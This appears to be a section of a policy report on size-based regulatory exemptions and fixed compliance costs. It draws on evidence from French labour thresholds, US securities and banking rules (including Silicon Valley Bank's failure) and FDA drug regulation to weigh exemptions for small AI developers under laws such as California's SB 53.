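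Some evidence of leakage comes from environmental regulation. Kaplow cites Becker and Henderson (2000), whose evidence suggests that US production shifted to new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this contributed to worse air quality. Kaplow also cites Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), who found a large increase in small companies in hazardous industries where firms were liable for harm. Such companies often cannot pay damages, so lawsuits deter them less. This weakens one argument for exempting them from safety rules, that courts can deal with any harm afterwards.

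### France's 50-employee threshold

French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a health and safety committee, a profit-sharing plan and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these duties from how firms respond to them. It uses tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and bases its main results on manufacturing firms in 2000.

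In most countries the number of firms falls with size according to a power law, which looks like a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In France the line breaks at 50 employees. There are more firms than the power law implies just below that threshold, especially with 49 employees, and fewer from 50 to about 58. Beyond that the line continues at the same slope but lower down. The size of the drop indicates how much the duties add to the cost of each worker, while the excess and shortfall around the threshold help to identify any fixed cost.

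Garicano and colleagues found that the duties cost the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. They estimated a negative fixed cost, about −94% of one worker's annual wage. The total cost at 50 employees is therefore about 21% of one worker's annual wage, or 0.4% of the wage bill, and it rises to about 2.1% of the wage bill at 500 employees. This increase with firm size is the opposite of what F/q predicts. If the estimates are right, larger firms' ability to spread fixed costs is not a good reason to exempt French firms with fewer than 50 employees from these duties.

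Roys and Gourio, in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, studied the same threshold but modelled the duties as a one-off cost that a firm pays when it first reaches 50 employees. They estimated this cost at about one year's average salary. But Garicano and colleagues found that firms that had passed 50 in the previous five years also bunched at 49, which they would have little reason to do if they had already paid the whole cost.

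French firms just below the 50-employee threshold adjusted by having their staff work longer, about 1,710 hours a year compared with an expected 1,650, and by investing more per worker. To check whether firms were also splitting into subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, Garicano and colleagues separated independent firms from subsidiaries of larger groups. Both showed the break at 50, so splitting cannot explain all of it. The break was less pronounced when they counted each group as one firm, which suggests that some groups did divide their staff among subsidiaries.

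The duties reduce welfare by an estimated 3.4% of GDP and eliminate about 140,000 jobs if French wages adjust only 70% as much as they would in a fully flexible market. With fully flexible wages, the welfare loss is 1.3% of GDP. Small firms gain because wages fall and the duties don't apply to them, while workers and large firms lose. In the main estimate, small firms end up about 6% larger and large firms about 5% smaller, so this threshold works against large incumbents.

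These figures compare France with an economy that has no such duties, so they cannot be used to judge whether a uniform rule would be better. Distorted firm sizes also account for little of the loss. With flexible wages, lost output is only 0.02% of GDP, and almost all the rest of the loss is the cost of complying. Roys and Gourio likewise found that removing the threshold would raise productivity by only about 0.3% if the number of firms stayed the same.

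The estimates also do not count benefits such as fewer accidents. Garicano and colleagues point out that wages do not fall above 50 employees, although they might if workers valued the protections enough to accept lower pay. This is only weak evidence that workers do not value them that much, because the paper's main estimate assumes that French wages cannot fall freely.

### US securities thresholds

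The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required public companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an outside auditor check them. Regulators gave relief to companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million. Kaplow reports that Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) showed that firms stayed small to avoid the stricter reporting requirements. Kaplow also cites Holder, Karim and Robin (2013), who found that the quality of exempt firms' financial reports suffered compared with firms slightly above the threshold.

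Other research suggests that the response was modest. *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* compares the number of companies just below $75 million with the number that a smooth distribution would predict. It finds no bunching from 1993 to 2002, modest bunching from 2003 to 2009 and almost none from 2010 to 2015. The bunching began only after the law passed, so the law probably caused it. It may have faded because compliance became cheaper.

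In *Regulatory costs of being public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) found significant bunching of companies around three public-float thresholds. They estimated regulatory costs from this bunching by modelling how companies weigh compliance costs against the cost of distorting their finances to stay below a threshold (CLS Blue Sky Blog). Columbia Business School reports the estimates as 1.2% to 1.8% of market value for companies near the thresholds and 4.3% for the median US public company.

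These percentages depend heavily on the model. Many companies will reduce their float to escape even a minor rule if doing so is cheap, but few will if it is expensive, even when the rule is a heavy burden. *Estimating Firms' Responses* warns that nobody can observe this cost, so we can't work out what a rule costs from the amount of bunching alone. A company's choice also doesn't reflect any benefit of the rule to the public, such as fewer frauds.

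Ewens and colleagues did not estimate the loss to society. They did find that compliance costs explain only a small fraction of the fall in the number of US public companies, from more than 8,000 in the 1990s to about 4,000, which many people blame on regulation. The costs discouraged private companies from going public more than they encouraged public companies to leave the stock market. A Cato Institute summary of the study suggests that this is because companies pay some of the costs upfront and cannot recover them by leaving.

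### Sharp cutoffs and gradual duties

Lawmakers can reduce bunching by making duties rise gradually. In the earlier example, a duty that cost $1 million began at $500 million in revenue. If the cost instead rose steadily from zero at $500 million to $1 million at $600 million, each extra dollar of revenue in that range would add ten cents of profit and one cent of compliance cost, so a firm would always profit from growing.

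Few duties can rise this smoothly. For example, a developer cannot usefully write only part of a safety framework. The practical alternative is to add duties in steps, as the European Union's chemical rules do as tonnage increases. Bradford gives the example of a law on access for disabled people that requires Braille signs in small buildings, then adds flashing alarms in medium-sized ones and elevators in large ones.

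Splitting one large duty into several smaller ones with well-separated cutoffs reduces the total distortion. Suppose that, without any duties, there would be one firm for every $1 million of revenue above the cutoff. A single duty costing $1 million holds back ten firms by an average of $5 million each, for a total of $50 million in lost revenue. Four duties costing $250,000 each hold back two or three firms apiece by an average of $1.25 million, for a total of about $12.5 million, a quarter as much.

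The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* (2025) recommends more tiers for this reason. It argues that US agencies withdraw relief before growing firms are large enough to comply cheaply, and cites the peak in compliance spending near 500 employees.

More tiers also cost more to run. Officials have to justify and update each cutoff, firms have to track which duties they owe, and inspectors have more boundaries to check. Each tier brings its own fixed cost, so the smallest firms may still need a full exemption. Many small steps can add up to a serious obstacle to growth even if none causes visible bunching. Portugal's labour laws have many size thresholds, and its firm sizes show no clear spike like the one in France, but Braguinsky, Branstetter and Regateiro (2011) found that the laws still substantially affected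 productivity.

For frontier AI, extra tiers would probably save little, because few companies train such models and fewer still are close to any one cutoff.

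## Evidence from banking

US banks are useful for studying the effects of fixed costs and thresholds, because every bank reports its balance sheet to the government each quarter and Congress has tied many duties to total assets. They also provide a way to examine the opposite worry, that lighter rules reduce safety, because a large bank failed in 2023 under rules that Congress and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had recently relaxed.

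### Compliance costs by bank size

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, an association of state regulators, surveys community banks every year. These are mostly local lenders with less than $10 billion in assets. They report their compliance spending in five categories: staff, data processing, accounting, consulting and legal advice. *Scale Matters*, a 2016 analysis by Dahl, Meyer and Neely for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compared this spending for 2014 with the banks' noninterest expense, which is roughly everything a bank spends except interest. Staff made up more than 60% of compliance spending in every size group. Compliance staff accounted for 5.3% of noninterest expense at the smallest banks and a smaller share at larger ones.

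A later St. Louis Fed report pooled the surveys from 2014 to 2016, with responses from more than 1,000 banks. According to CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report*, compliance accounted for nearly 10% of noninterest expense at banks with less than $100 million in assets and just over 5% at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. The average was about 7%.

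The gap is much smaller than a purely fixed cost would produce. Suppose a bank in the larger group has 100 times the noninterest expense of one in the smaller group. A fixed cost equal to 10% of the small bank's expense would be only 0.1% of the large bank's. The reported shares fit a fixed cost of about 5% of the small bank's expense plus a variable cost of about 5% of any bank's expense. On that reading, only about half of what the smallest banks spend on compliance is fixed. This may overestimate the variable part, because larger banks have some duties that smaller ones do not.

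Small banks seem to get less relief from exemptions than the small firms that Trebbi and colleagues studied. Even a tiny bank takes insured deposits, so it still has to satisfy examiners.

Siems (2025) repeated the comparison for CSBS using surveys from 2015 to 2024, matched the answers to the banks' financial reports, and divided the banks into four groups by assets. The table shows the share of each kind of spending that banks attributed to compliance, as published in Independent Banker's *CSBS* (2025).

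| Kind of spending | Smallest banks | Largest banks surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 11% to 15.5% | 6% to 10% |
| Data processing | 16.5% to 22% | 10% to 14% |
| Consulting | 50% to 64% | 19% to 30% |

Consulting shows the widest gap, perhaps because small banks have fewer in-house specialists. Williams (2025) quotes Siems and a colleague, who concluded that regulatory costs behave "more like a fixed overhead cost than a variable one". They are right about the direction, but if the costs were mostly fixed, the relative burden would almost disappear at the largest banks in the table, and it does not.

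All these figures are bankers' own estimates. Few banks keep separate accounts for compliance, and a banker who wants lighter rules has a reason to guess high. Opinions about regulation also change with politics. In the 2025 survey, regulatory burden fell from first to sixth among the external risks that worried community bankers. CSBS's *Net Interest Margins Bump Reg Burden as Top Community Bank Concern* (2025) links the drop to a changing political landscape.

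### Why new banks stopped opening after 2008

If compliance has a large fixed cost, heavier rules should discourage people from founding banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the number of new US banks fell from well over 100 a year to almost none. The Richmond Fed counted no new banks in 2012 and one in 2013.

McCord and Prescott (2014), in *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry*, found that the number of US commercial banks fell by 14% between 2007 and 2013, with the largest decline among banks with less than $100 million in assets. About two-thirds of the overall decline came from a lack of new banks. Existing banks failed or were sold at about the same rate as before the crisis.

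This finding is also a reason for caution about a popular survey result. Banking Exchange's *Reg burden hits small hardest* reports that 85% of bankers in one year's survey said regulatory costs were important when they considered offers to buy their bank. If those costs had driven many owners to sell, the exit rate should have risen after the crisis, when the rules became stricter.

McCord and Prescott's count fits the theory that new rules raised the cost of entry, but it fits equally well with a fall in the profits a new bank could expect. Banks earn much of their income from the difference between the interest they charge borrowers and the interest they pay depositors. When the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate nearly to zero, lending rates fell, but deposit rates were already too low to fall much further. A new bank could therefore expect only a thin margin, and few people wanted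 loans in the weak economy.

In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Adams and Gramlich (2014) tried to separate the effect of regulation on bank entry from the effects of the economy and interest rates. They modeled how economic conditions affect the decision to open a bank, using data from 1976 to 2013, a period with several recessions and large swings in interest rates. They estimated that at least 75% of the fall in entry after 2008 would have happened under the same economic conditions and interest rates even if the rules had not changed. The Richmond Fed, describing an earlier version of the study, puts the figure as high as 80%.

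Regulation may still have had a large effect, although people often read this result as proof that it did little. Suppose founders opened 100 banks a year before the crisis and one a year afterwards. Low interest rates and weak demand alone would have cut the number to about 25, so something else prevented about 24 more. If that was regulation, its effect in a healthy economy depends on how it works. It might prevent the same number of banks, 24 a year, leaving 76, or the same proportion, 96%, leaving four. Adams and Gramlich acknowledge that the effect of regulation on its own is harder to measure.

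Later events fit poorly with an explanation that relies mainly on interest rates. The Federal Reserve's main rate passed 5% in 2023, yet founders opened fewer than 20 banks in every year up to 2024. Regulation may therefore have mattered more than the 75% figure implies. Other changes, such as online competition and the cost of technology, could also have kept founders away. The model's estimate is also an extrapolation, because US interest rates were never close to zero between 1976 and the crisis.

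### Behaviour around the Dodd-Frank thresholds

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, set several thresholds based on a bank's assets. At $10 billion, a bank came under the supervision of a new consumer protection agency and lost some of its income from debit-card fees. At $50 billion, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, it faced tighter capital and liquidity rules, stress tests and a yearly plan for its own orderly closure. Capital is the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first, and liquidity is the cash and easily sold assets a bank keeps for withdrawals. The capital and liquidity rules became stricter again at $250 billion.

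Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, used an event study, which measures how share prices move when news about a law arrives. The results implied that investors expected higher net regulatory costs for banks above the thresholds. Banks just below a threshold then grew more slowly than other banks, in both total assets and loans.

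*Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* found that banks grew more slowly as they approached $10 billion in assets, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits, and then grew faster as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks. A bank that reaches only $10.1 billion must pay for the new duties with little extra income, while one that jumps to $13 billion can spread the cost over much more business. A threshold meant to protect smaller banks can therefore encourage some of them to merge.

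*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) estimates the cost of the duties from this behaviour. Suppose each extra $1 billion in assets would earn a bank $5 million a year. If banks that could reach $10.4 billion stay below $10 billion, the duties must cost them more than $2 million a year. If banks that could reach $10.8 billion cross the threshold, the duties must cost them less than $4 million a year. The paper's model applies this reasoning to the whole distribution of bank sizes.

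Estimates from bunching, which infer a rule's cost from how many firms stay just below its size threshold, put Dodd-Frank's costs significantly below the banks' own estimates, though still substantial. These figures depend heavily on the model, but a study of another industry points the same way. *The Cost of Private Fund Regulation*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2023), applied the same method to investment advisers, who can avoid the heaviest rules if they manage less than $150 million. It found that the regulator had predicted compliance costs far more accurately than most of the industry's commenters. AI companies' claims about the cost of a proposed safety rule should probably be adjusted downward too.

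In 2019, the Federal Reserve replaced the single threshold at $50 billion with four categories, each adding a smaller set of duties. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, which covers 2016 to 2023, found that the new system reduced bunching. This finding supports the argument for several small steps instead of one large one. But the new system also reduced the duties of many of the banks it covered, including Silicon Valley Bank.

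### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Congress raised the main threshold for enhanced supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of 2018. As the Federal Register (2026) explains, the law also let the Federal Reserve apply the enhanced standards to banks with at least $100 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017) had already described how hard it is to choose such a threshold. Banks vary nearly continuously in size, and no size clearly separates those whose failure would endanger the financial system from the rest.

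In 2019, the Federal Reserve sorted banks into four categories based mostly on their assets, but a bank's activities could also move it into a stricter category. American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* lists the measures.

| Category | Which banks it covers |
|---|---|
| I | The eight US banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system |
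| II | $700 billion or more in assets, or over $100 billion in assets with over $75 billion in cross-border activity |
| III | Over $250 billion in assets, or over $75 billion in nonbank assets, short-term wholesale funding or off-balance-sheet exposure |
| IV | Other banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets |

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and belonged to category IV, which had the lightest rules. It lent to technology start-ups and held their deposits, and had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling securities and needed new capital. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured. Depositors therefore had good reason to leave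 quickly. They withdrew $40 billion on 9 March, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed it that morning.

None of the measures in the table would have detected this weakness. SVB was in danger because it had so many uninsured depositors in one industry, who could all panic at once, and the categories did not take this into account.

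In a review published that April and led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed SVB's managers and directors for failing to manage their risks. It also found that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and that when they did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. In the review's fourth finding, the Federal Reserve concluded that its response to the 2018 law, along with a shift in supervisory policy, had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive.

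Barr's review of SVB's failure, as quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), says that higher requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient. SVB would have had to hold more capital and more liquid assets, which might have bought it time or reduced the loss.

Critics replied, with good evidence, that the bank's managers and supervisors mattered far more than the threshold. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reports that SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks, so examiners had already found many problems there. The law firm Davis Polk pointed out that Barr's review was a hurried self-assessment by the supervisory staff. It preferred a later report by the Federal Reserve's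 inspector general, which put more of the blame on supervisors and, in the firm's reading, criticised the relaxed rules only for banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets.

In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, announced the first findings of a new review by the consulting firm Starling. According to Once's account of the speech, supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the collapse. Examiners thought it safer for themselves to do nothing than to act and be wrong, and they were unsure who had the authority to decide. Bowman said that the 2018 law's mandate to tailor rules to different banks had not caused the delays.

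That conclusion concerns only why supervisors acted slowly. It does not address Barr's separate point that SVB was allowed to hold less capital and fewer liquid assets. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion because the Federal Reserve has not released the full report. Bowman, who commissioned the review, wants to relax bank rules further, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review an attempt to rewrite history. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary findings as an assessment of three earlier government reviews, so they add little new evidence so far.

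Most plausibly, poor management and slow supervision caused SVB's failure, and the relaxed rules left less room for error. SVB is therefore a weaker example of the danger of exemptions than people often claim. The government had not exempted it from supervision, and the Federal Reserve could have kept stricter rules for a bank of its size without asking Congress.

The 2019 rules treated SVB as too small to threaten the financial system. Barr wrote that contagion from the bank had consequences for the system that the rules' categories had not taken into account. Federal officials responded with an emergency rescue of SVB's depositors, protecting deposits above the usual insurance limit of $250,000.

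### Bank thresholds in 2026

Three years after SVB's collapse, the Federal Reserve is planning to raise thresholds again. In January 2026 Bowman suggested linking them to nominal GDP, the size of the economy before adjusting for inflation. *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* calculates that this would move five banks out of category III and two others below the large-bank threshold. An analyst quoted by Banking Dive estimated that the $100 billion threshold would rise to $140–150 billion, the $250 billion one to $350–370 billion, and the $700 billion one to about $1 trillion.

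The case for the change is that a fixed dollar threshold covers more banks every year, even if none of them becomes riskier. Banks also say that crossing $100 billion can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year, according to *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), the Chinese newspaper 证券时报's account of a Reuters report. For a bank that earns 1% on $100 billion in assets, $50 million would be 5% of its profit. That is noticeable but hardly ruinous, and Alvero and colleagues' results suggest that the banks' figure is too high.

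Large banks also still rearrange their business to stay below a threshold. The analyst in Banking Dive's report believes that US Bancorp has been selling assets and packaging loans into securities to delay reaching $700 billion. The loans then move to investors whom the bank rules may not cover, which is a form of leakage.

Higher thresholds would probably lead to more mergers among mid-sized banks. Banks with $50 billion to $700 billion in assets announced only 33 acquisitions of other banks in the past decade, and lawyers and analysts expect more once a merger no longer brings heavier duties. One banking executive told Reuters that larger regional banks could then compete better with the four biggest consumer banks. Critics expect customers to have fewer banks to choose from and bank failures to do more damage. Both could be right, since a merger can increase competition among the largest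 banks while reducing it in a particular town.

The Federal Reserve cannot make all of these changes alone because Congress wrote some duties into law, including stress tests for banks above $100 billion and the enhanced standards above $250 billion. In September, Williams reported on a Senate bill to index bank thresholds (*Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*, 2026). On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve was still developing its own proposal to update its thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

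One proposal would tighten a rule that mattered in SVB's case, even as the thresholds for other duties rise. In March 2026 regulators proposed that banks with $100 billion to $700 billion in assets count most unrealised gains and losses on securities in their capital, with five years to adjust (Orrick, 2026). SVB did not have to do this, so its official capital looked healthy while its bonds were losing value. Lawmakers can likewise keep a light regime for mid-sized AI firms and add the one duty that would expose a known danger.

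### What carries over to AI

The part of the banking evidence that applies best to AI is the spread of Silicon Valley Bank's failure beyond the bank. Its owners could lose only what they had invested, and the bank had little reason to pay to protect depositors elsewhere. An AI developer likewise has little reason to pay to protect outsiders from a model that escapes a test or helps a criminal. In both industries, a firm's own losses are therefore a poor guide to how much it should spend on safety.

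SVB's 31 open findings point to a problem that AI laws could also have, and that moving a threshold would not fix. A developer above the threshold may file all the reports the law requires while officials lack the confidence or authority to act on them.

The banking record is less useful for deciding which AI developers to exempt, because a developer's revenue does not limit the harm its model can do. A bank's assets measure exposure fairly well because they limit how much of other people's money it can lose. A bank with $50 million in assets can cost its depositors and their insurer about $50 million at most, though panic can add to the damage. Silicon Valley Bank's failure showed that assets are an imperfect measure, but it was still one of the 20 largest US banks.

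Exemption also removes less oversight in banking. A new bank needs a licence before it can take deposits, and even the smallest has to hold capital and admit examiners. Lighter rules for community banks remove some duties but keep the banks under supervision. A developer below the thresholds in California's SB 53 may have no supervisor at all, so evidence that small banks do little harm under light rules does not show that small AI developers would do little harm without any.

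Fixed thresholds also become outdated in different ways. Economic growth and inflation push more banks above a fixed dollar threshold, so bankers ask for a higher one. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold will gradually cover more developers for the same reason. Its compute threshold has the opposite problem, because the models below it become more capable each year. Indexing both thresholds to economic growth, as Bowman proposes for banks, would let even more capable models fall below the compute threshold.

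## Evidence from pharmaceuticals

US drug law gives small companies little relief from its main duty, which is to prove that a drug is safe and effective. A start-up with one product has to meet the same standard as Pfizer, so the industry shows the effects of a heavy fixed cost when almost nobody is exempt. Pharmacies that mix their own medicines are an exception, and in 2012 one of them caused a deadly outbreak.

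### What the 1962 law required

From 1938, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the US had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that the drug was safe. It did not have to show that the drug worked, and almost nobody supervised its tests on patients. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* describes the result for thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. An FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the US market. But 1,200 doctors had already received more than 2.5 million tablets under an exemption for research. About 20,000 patients took the drug, and ten babies had birth defects as a result.

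Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. A company now had to support its claims for a drug with "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including trials on patients. It had to submit its plans to the FDA before testing on people, and it could no longer start selling a drug just because the agency had missed a deadline. According to Seidman, the drug company Parke-Davis filed 27 pages for a product in 1938, 430 pages for one in 1958 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

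Trials are a fixed cost for each drug, whereas a safety framework is a fixed cost for the whole firm. A company with ten new drugs needs ten sets of trials, so being large does not make each set much cheaper.

Large companies have a bigger advantage in bearing risk. By the 1970s, fewer than one in ten drugs that entered human testing reached the market. If each drug has a one in ten chance of success, a firm testing one drug has a 90% chance of ending up with nothing, while a firm testing 20 unrelated drugs has a 12% chance.

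*Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry* (Danzon and Keuffel, 2014) cites estimates that the average cost of an approved drug rose from $138 million in the 1970s to between $1.2 billion and $1.3 billion. These figures include spending on drugs that failed, and about half of the total is the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. Regulation explains only part of the rise, because companies have also moved on to harder diseases and insurers want evidence that a drug is worth its price.

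### Whether the law caused the fall in new drugs

US companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 law. Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit a model that predicted new drugs from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model forecast 41 new drugs a year for the period after the law, so Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall of about 25 a year to the law.

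That is a lot to conclude from a model fitted to 15 annual observations. Introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The model accounts for that earlier fall, but it includes nothing about the state of science. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas object in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman attributes to regulation everything the model cannot explain. Researchers may have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s, for example, or thalidomide may have made doctors and companies more cautious regardless of the law. Better toxicity tests would also have raised costs without any new rule.

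Grabowski and colleagues compared the US with the United Kingdom to separate these explanations, since a shortage of discoveries would affect both countries but the US law applied only in the US. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell sixfold in the US and threefold in the UK. If causes common to both countries account for a threefold fall, something specific to the US made each new drug about twice as expensive. Danzon and Keuffel report that Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the law multiplied the cost by 2.3. This may be too low, because British companies also wanted to sell in the US, so the law probably discouraged some of their research too.

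The law therefore probably caused much of the decline, but not all of it. It is less clear whether the decline harmed patients. The FDA argued at first that only unimportant drugs had disappeared. If so, the average new drug should have taken a larger share of the market afterwards. Figures from Grabowski and colleagues imply that it did not, since each new drug accounted for about 0.09% of all prescription drug sales in 1957–61 and 0.07% in 1967–71. Peltzman also found no increase, although companies had begun to concentrate on diseases with larger markets, as one would expect when each product has a higher fixed cost.

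Peltzman also concluded that the law had not reduced the proportion of ineffective drugs, but the study's data suggest that it may have. Using evaluations by the American Medical Association, Peltzman classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or no better than an alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The proportion halved, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, Peltzman put the waste on ineffective new drugs before the law at only about $17 million a year, so even eliminating it completely would not have outweighed the estimated losses. Overall, Peltzman estimated that the law cost consumers as much as a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

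That estimate leaves out any gain in safety and assumes the law caused the whole shortfall. Danzon and Keuffel warn that it may therefore overstate the costs and understate the benefits.

### Which firms lost

Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that a rise in costs did not affect all drug companies equally. They measured innovation by the sales of new drugs in their first three years.

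| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Firms that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest firms' share of innovation | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest firms' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

By 1971, there was strong evidence that drug development had become more concentrated. The largest firms' share of innovation had almost doubled, though only in the second period after the law. Their share of total sales had not changed, but one would expect a delay because older drugs from many companies were still on the market. The innovation figures cover only 76 new drugs in five years, so a few big successes could have changed them substantially.

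Grabowski and Vernon think multinational companies coped better because they could test and sell drugs abroad first. In 1960–62, about a tenth of the US-discovered drugs on sale in Britain reached the US later than Britain or not at all. By 1972–74, the share was nearly two-thirds. A company with foreign operations could earn money from a drug abroad while it waited for FDA approval. It could also screen candidates in foreign trials and repeat trials in the US only for the promising ones. This is a form of leakage that favours incumbents, since a small domestic firm has no foreign branch.

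Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, tested directly whether the FDA's rules affected small and large firms differently. Thomas measured firm size by spending on research and development, and research productivity by what that spending yielded. The study used UK productivity trends as a proxy for how productivity at US firms would have changed without the FDA's rules, then estimated the rules' effect on firms of different sizes.

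Suppose, for example, that British productivity halves, so that research which once produced 100 drugs now produces 50. If the same research produces only 10 drugs at small US firms and 45 at large ones, the rules have reduced the small firms' total from 50 to 10, or by four-fifths, and the large firms' total from 50 to 45, or by a tenth. The fall from 100 to 50 does not count against the rules, because it happened in Britain too.

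Thomas found that regulation had devastated research productivity at smaller US firms, while the largest suffered only moderate declines. The largest firms also gained sales as competition weakened, which more than offset their research losses. This matches the earlier model in which large firms profit when a rule drives out their rivals. ITIF (2011), a US think tank's review of research on regulation and innovation, also interprets the study as showing that large firms gained market share at the expense of small ones.

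This is some of the clearest evidence that a safety rule can enrich the largest firms it covers. Its main weakness is the assumption that British trends show what would have happened to US firms of every size without the rule. If drug science was becoming more dependent on big laboratories, and British data did not fully reflect that, some of the harm to small US firms would have occurred anyway. The duty was also expensive and applied to every firm, so the result is a good argument against putting such a duty on small AI developers, but much weaker evidence about a law like California's SB 53, which spares them.

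Some of the damage to small firms may also be temporary. ITIF describes work by Hauptman and Roberts (1987) on young companies affected by a 1976 law that tightened medical device approval. The companies' output dropped sharply, then began to recover after four years, perhaps because managers had learned to work with the new rules.

### Licensing as a way round the fixed cost

Small firms now do much of the drug industry's research, which is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that regulation entrenches incumbents. FREOPP, a US think tank, reviewed 428 FDA approvals and financial data from more than 4,000 companies. It found that most new drug development happens at start-ups with little or no sales revenue, and that companies with at least $10 billion in annual sales rarely discover new drugs. FREOPP was arguing against the claim that high prices at large companies pay for innovation,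 so it had a reason to emphasise the start-ups' role. Its $10 billion threshold for a large company also leaves out many substantial firms.

Start-ups can survive because the firm that discovers a drug does not have to take it through approval itself. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) describes the usual arrangement. One company discovers a molecule and licenses it to another for clinical development, in return for an upfront payment and "milestone" payments as the drug progresses. A third company may then sell the drug.

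Suppose a start-up has a drug candidate with a 10% chance of approval. The drug would be worth $2 billion if approved, and the remaining trials cost $100 million. The project is therefore worth $100 million on average after paying for the trials, but the start-up cannot raise the money for them. A larger company offers $30 million now and $200 million on approval. The second payment is worth $20 million on average, so the start-up expects $50 million in total and the larger company expects the other $50 million. The start-up does not have to pay for the trials, and the larger company can spread the risk of failure over its other projects.

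Grabowski and Vernon noted in 1977 that exchanging information and negotiating a deal made licensing expensive. The seller knows more about a drug's flaws than the buyer does, so buyers will offer less. If only a few companies can afford late trials, they can also demand a larger share of the profit. Licensing therefore keeps drug discovery open to new firms, but not the later stages.

A start-up that licenses its drug may also benefit from its partner's history with the FDA. Carpenter and colleagues studied 766 drugs that companies submitted between 1979 and 2000, including many that never won approval, and confirmed that larger firms got faster decisions. Officials' familiarity with a firm explained 30% to 55% of the advantage. Familiarity and the faster treatment of early drugs for a disease together explained as much as 70%. They found no consistent sign that lobbying or political influence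 mattered. An incumbent can therefore have an advantage because officials know its work, even when the regulator is honest.

An AI start-up could likewise sell a model to a larger developer that already has a safety framework and staff to run it. But a patent lets a drug company show a buyer its molecule without losing control of it, while an AI firm's value often lies in methods it keeps secret. A drug start-up can also find a partner before the most expensive duties begin, whereas an AI developer that must satisfy a rule before training has no finished model to sell.

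### User fees and their tiers

Companies also pay the FDA to review their applications. Congress introduced these fees for new drugs in 1992 so that the agency could hire more reviewers. Danzon and Keuffel report that the median approval time for priority drugs fell from 14.9 months in 1993 to 6.7 months in 2003. They also cite Olson (2000), which found that a firm's characteristics no longer predicted its review time after the fees were introduced. If Olson is right, funding more reviewers helped small firms more than an exemption from review safely could have.

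In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million, up from just under $2 million in 2013. A business with fewer than 500 employees, counting its affiliates, can have the fee waived for its first application if it has no approved drug on the market. The waiver helps a start-up that is short of cash, but it saves less than 0.5% of a $1 billion development cost, and the start-up must still provide the same evidence.

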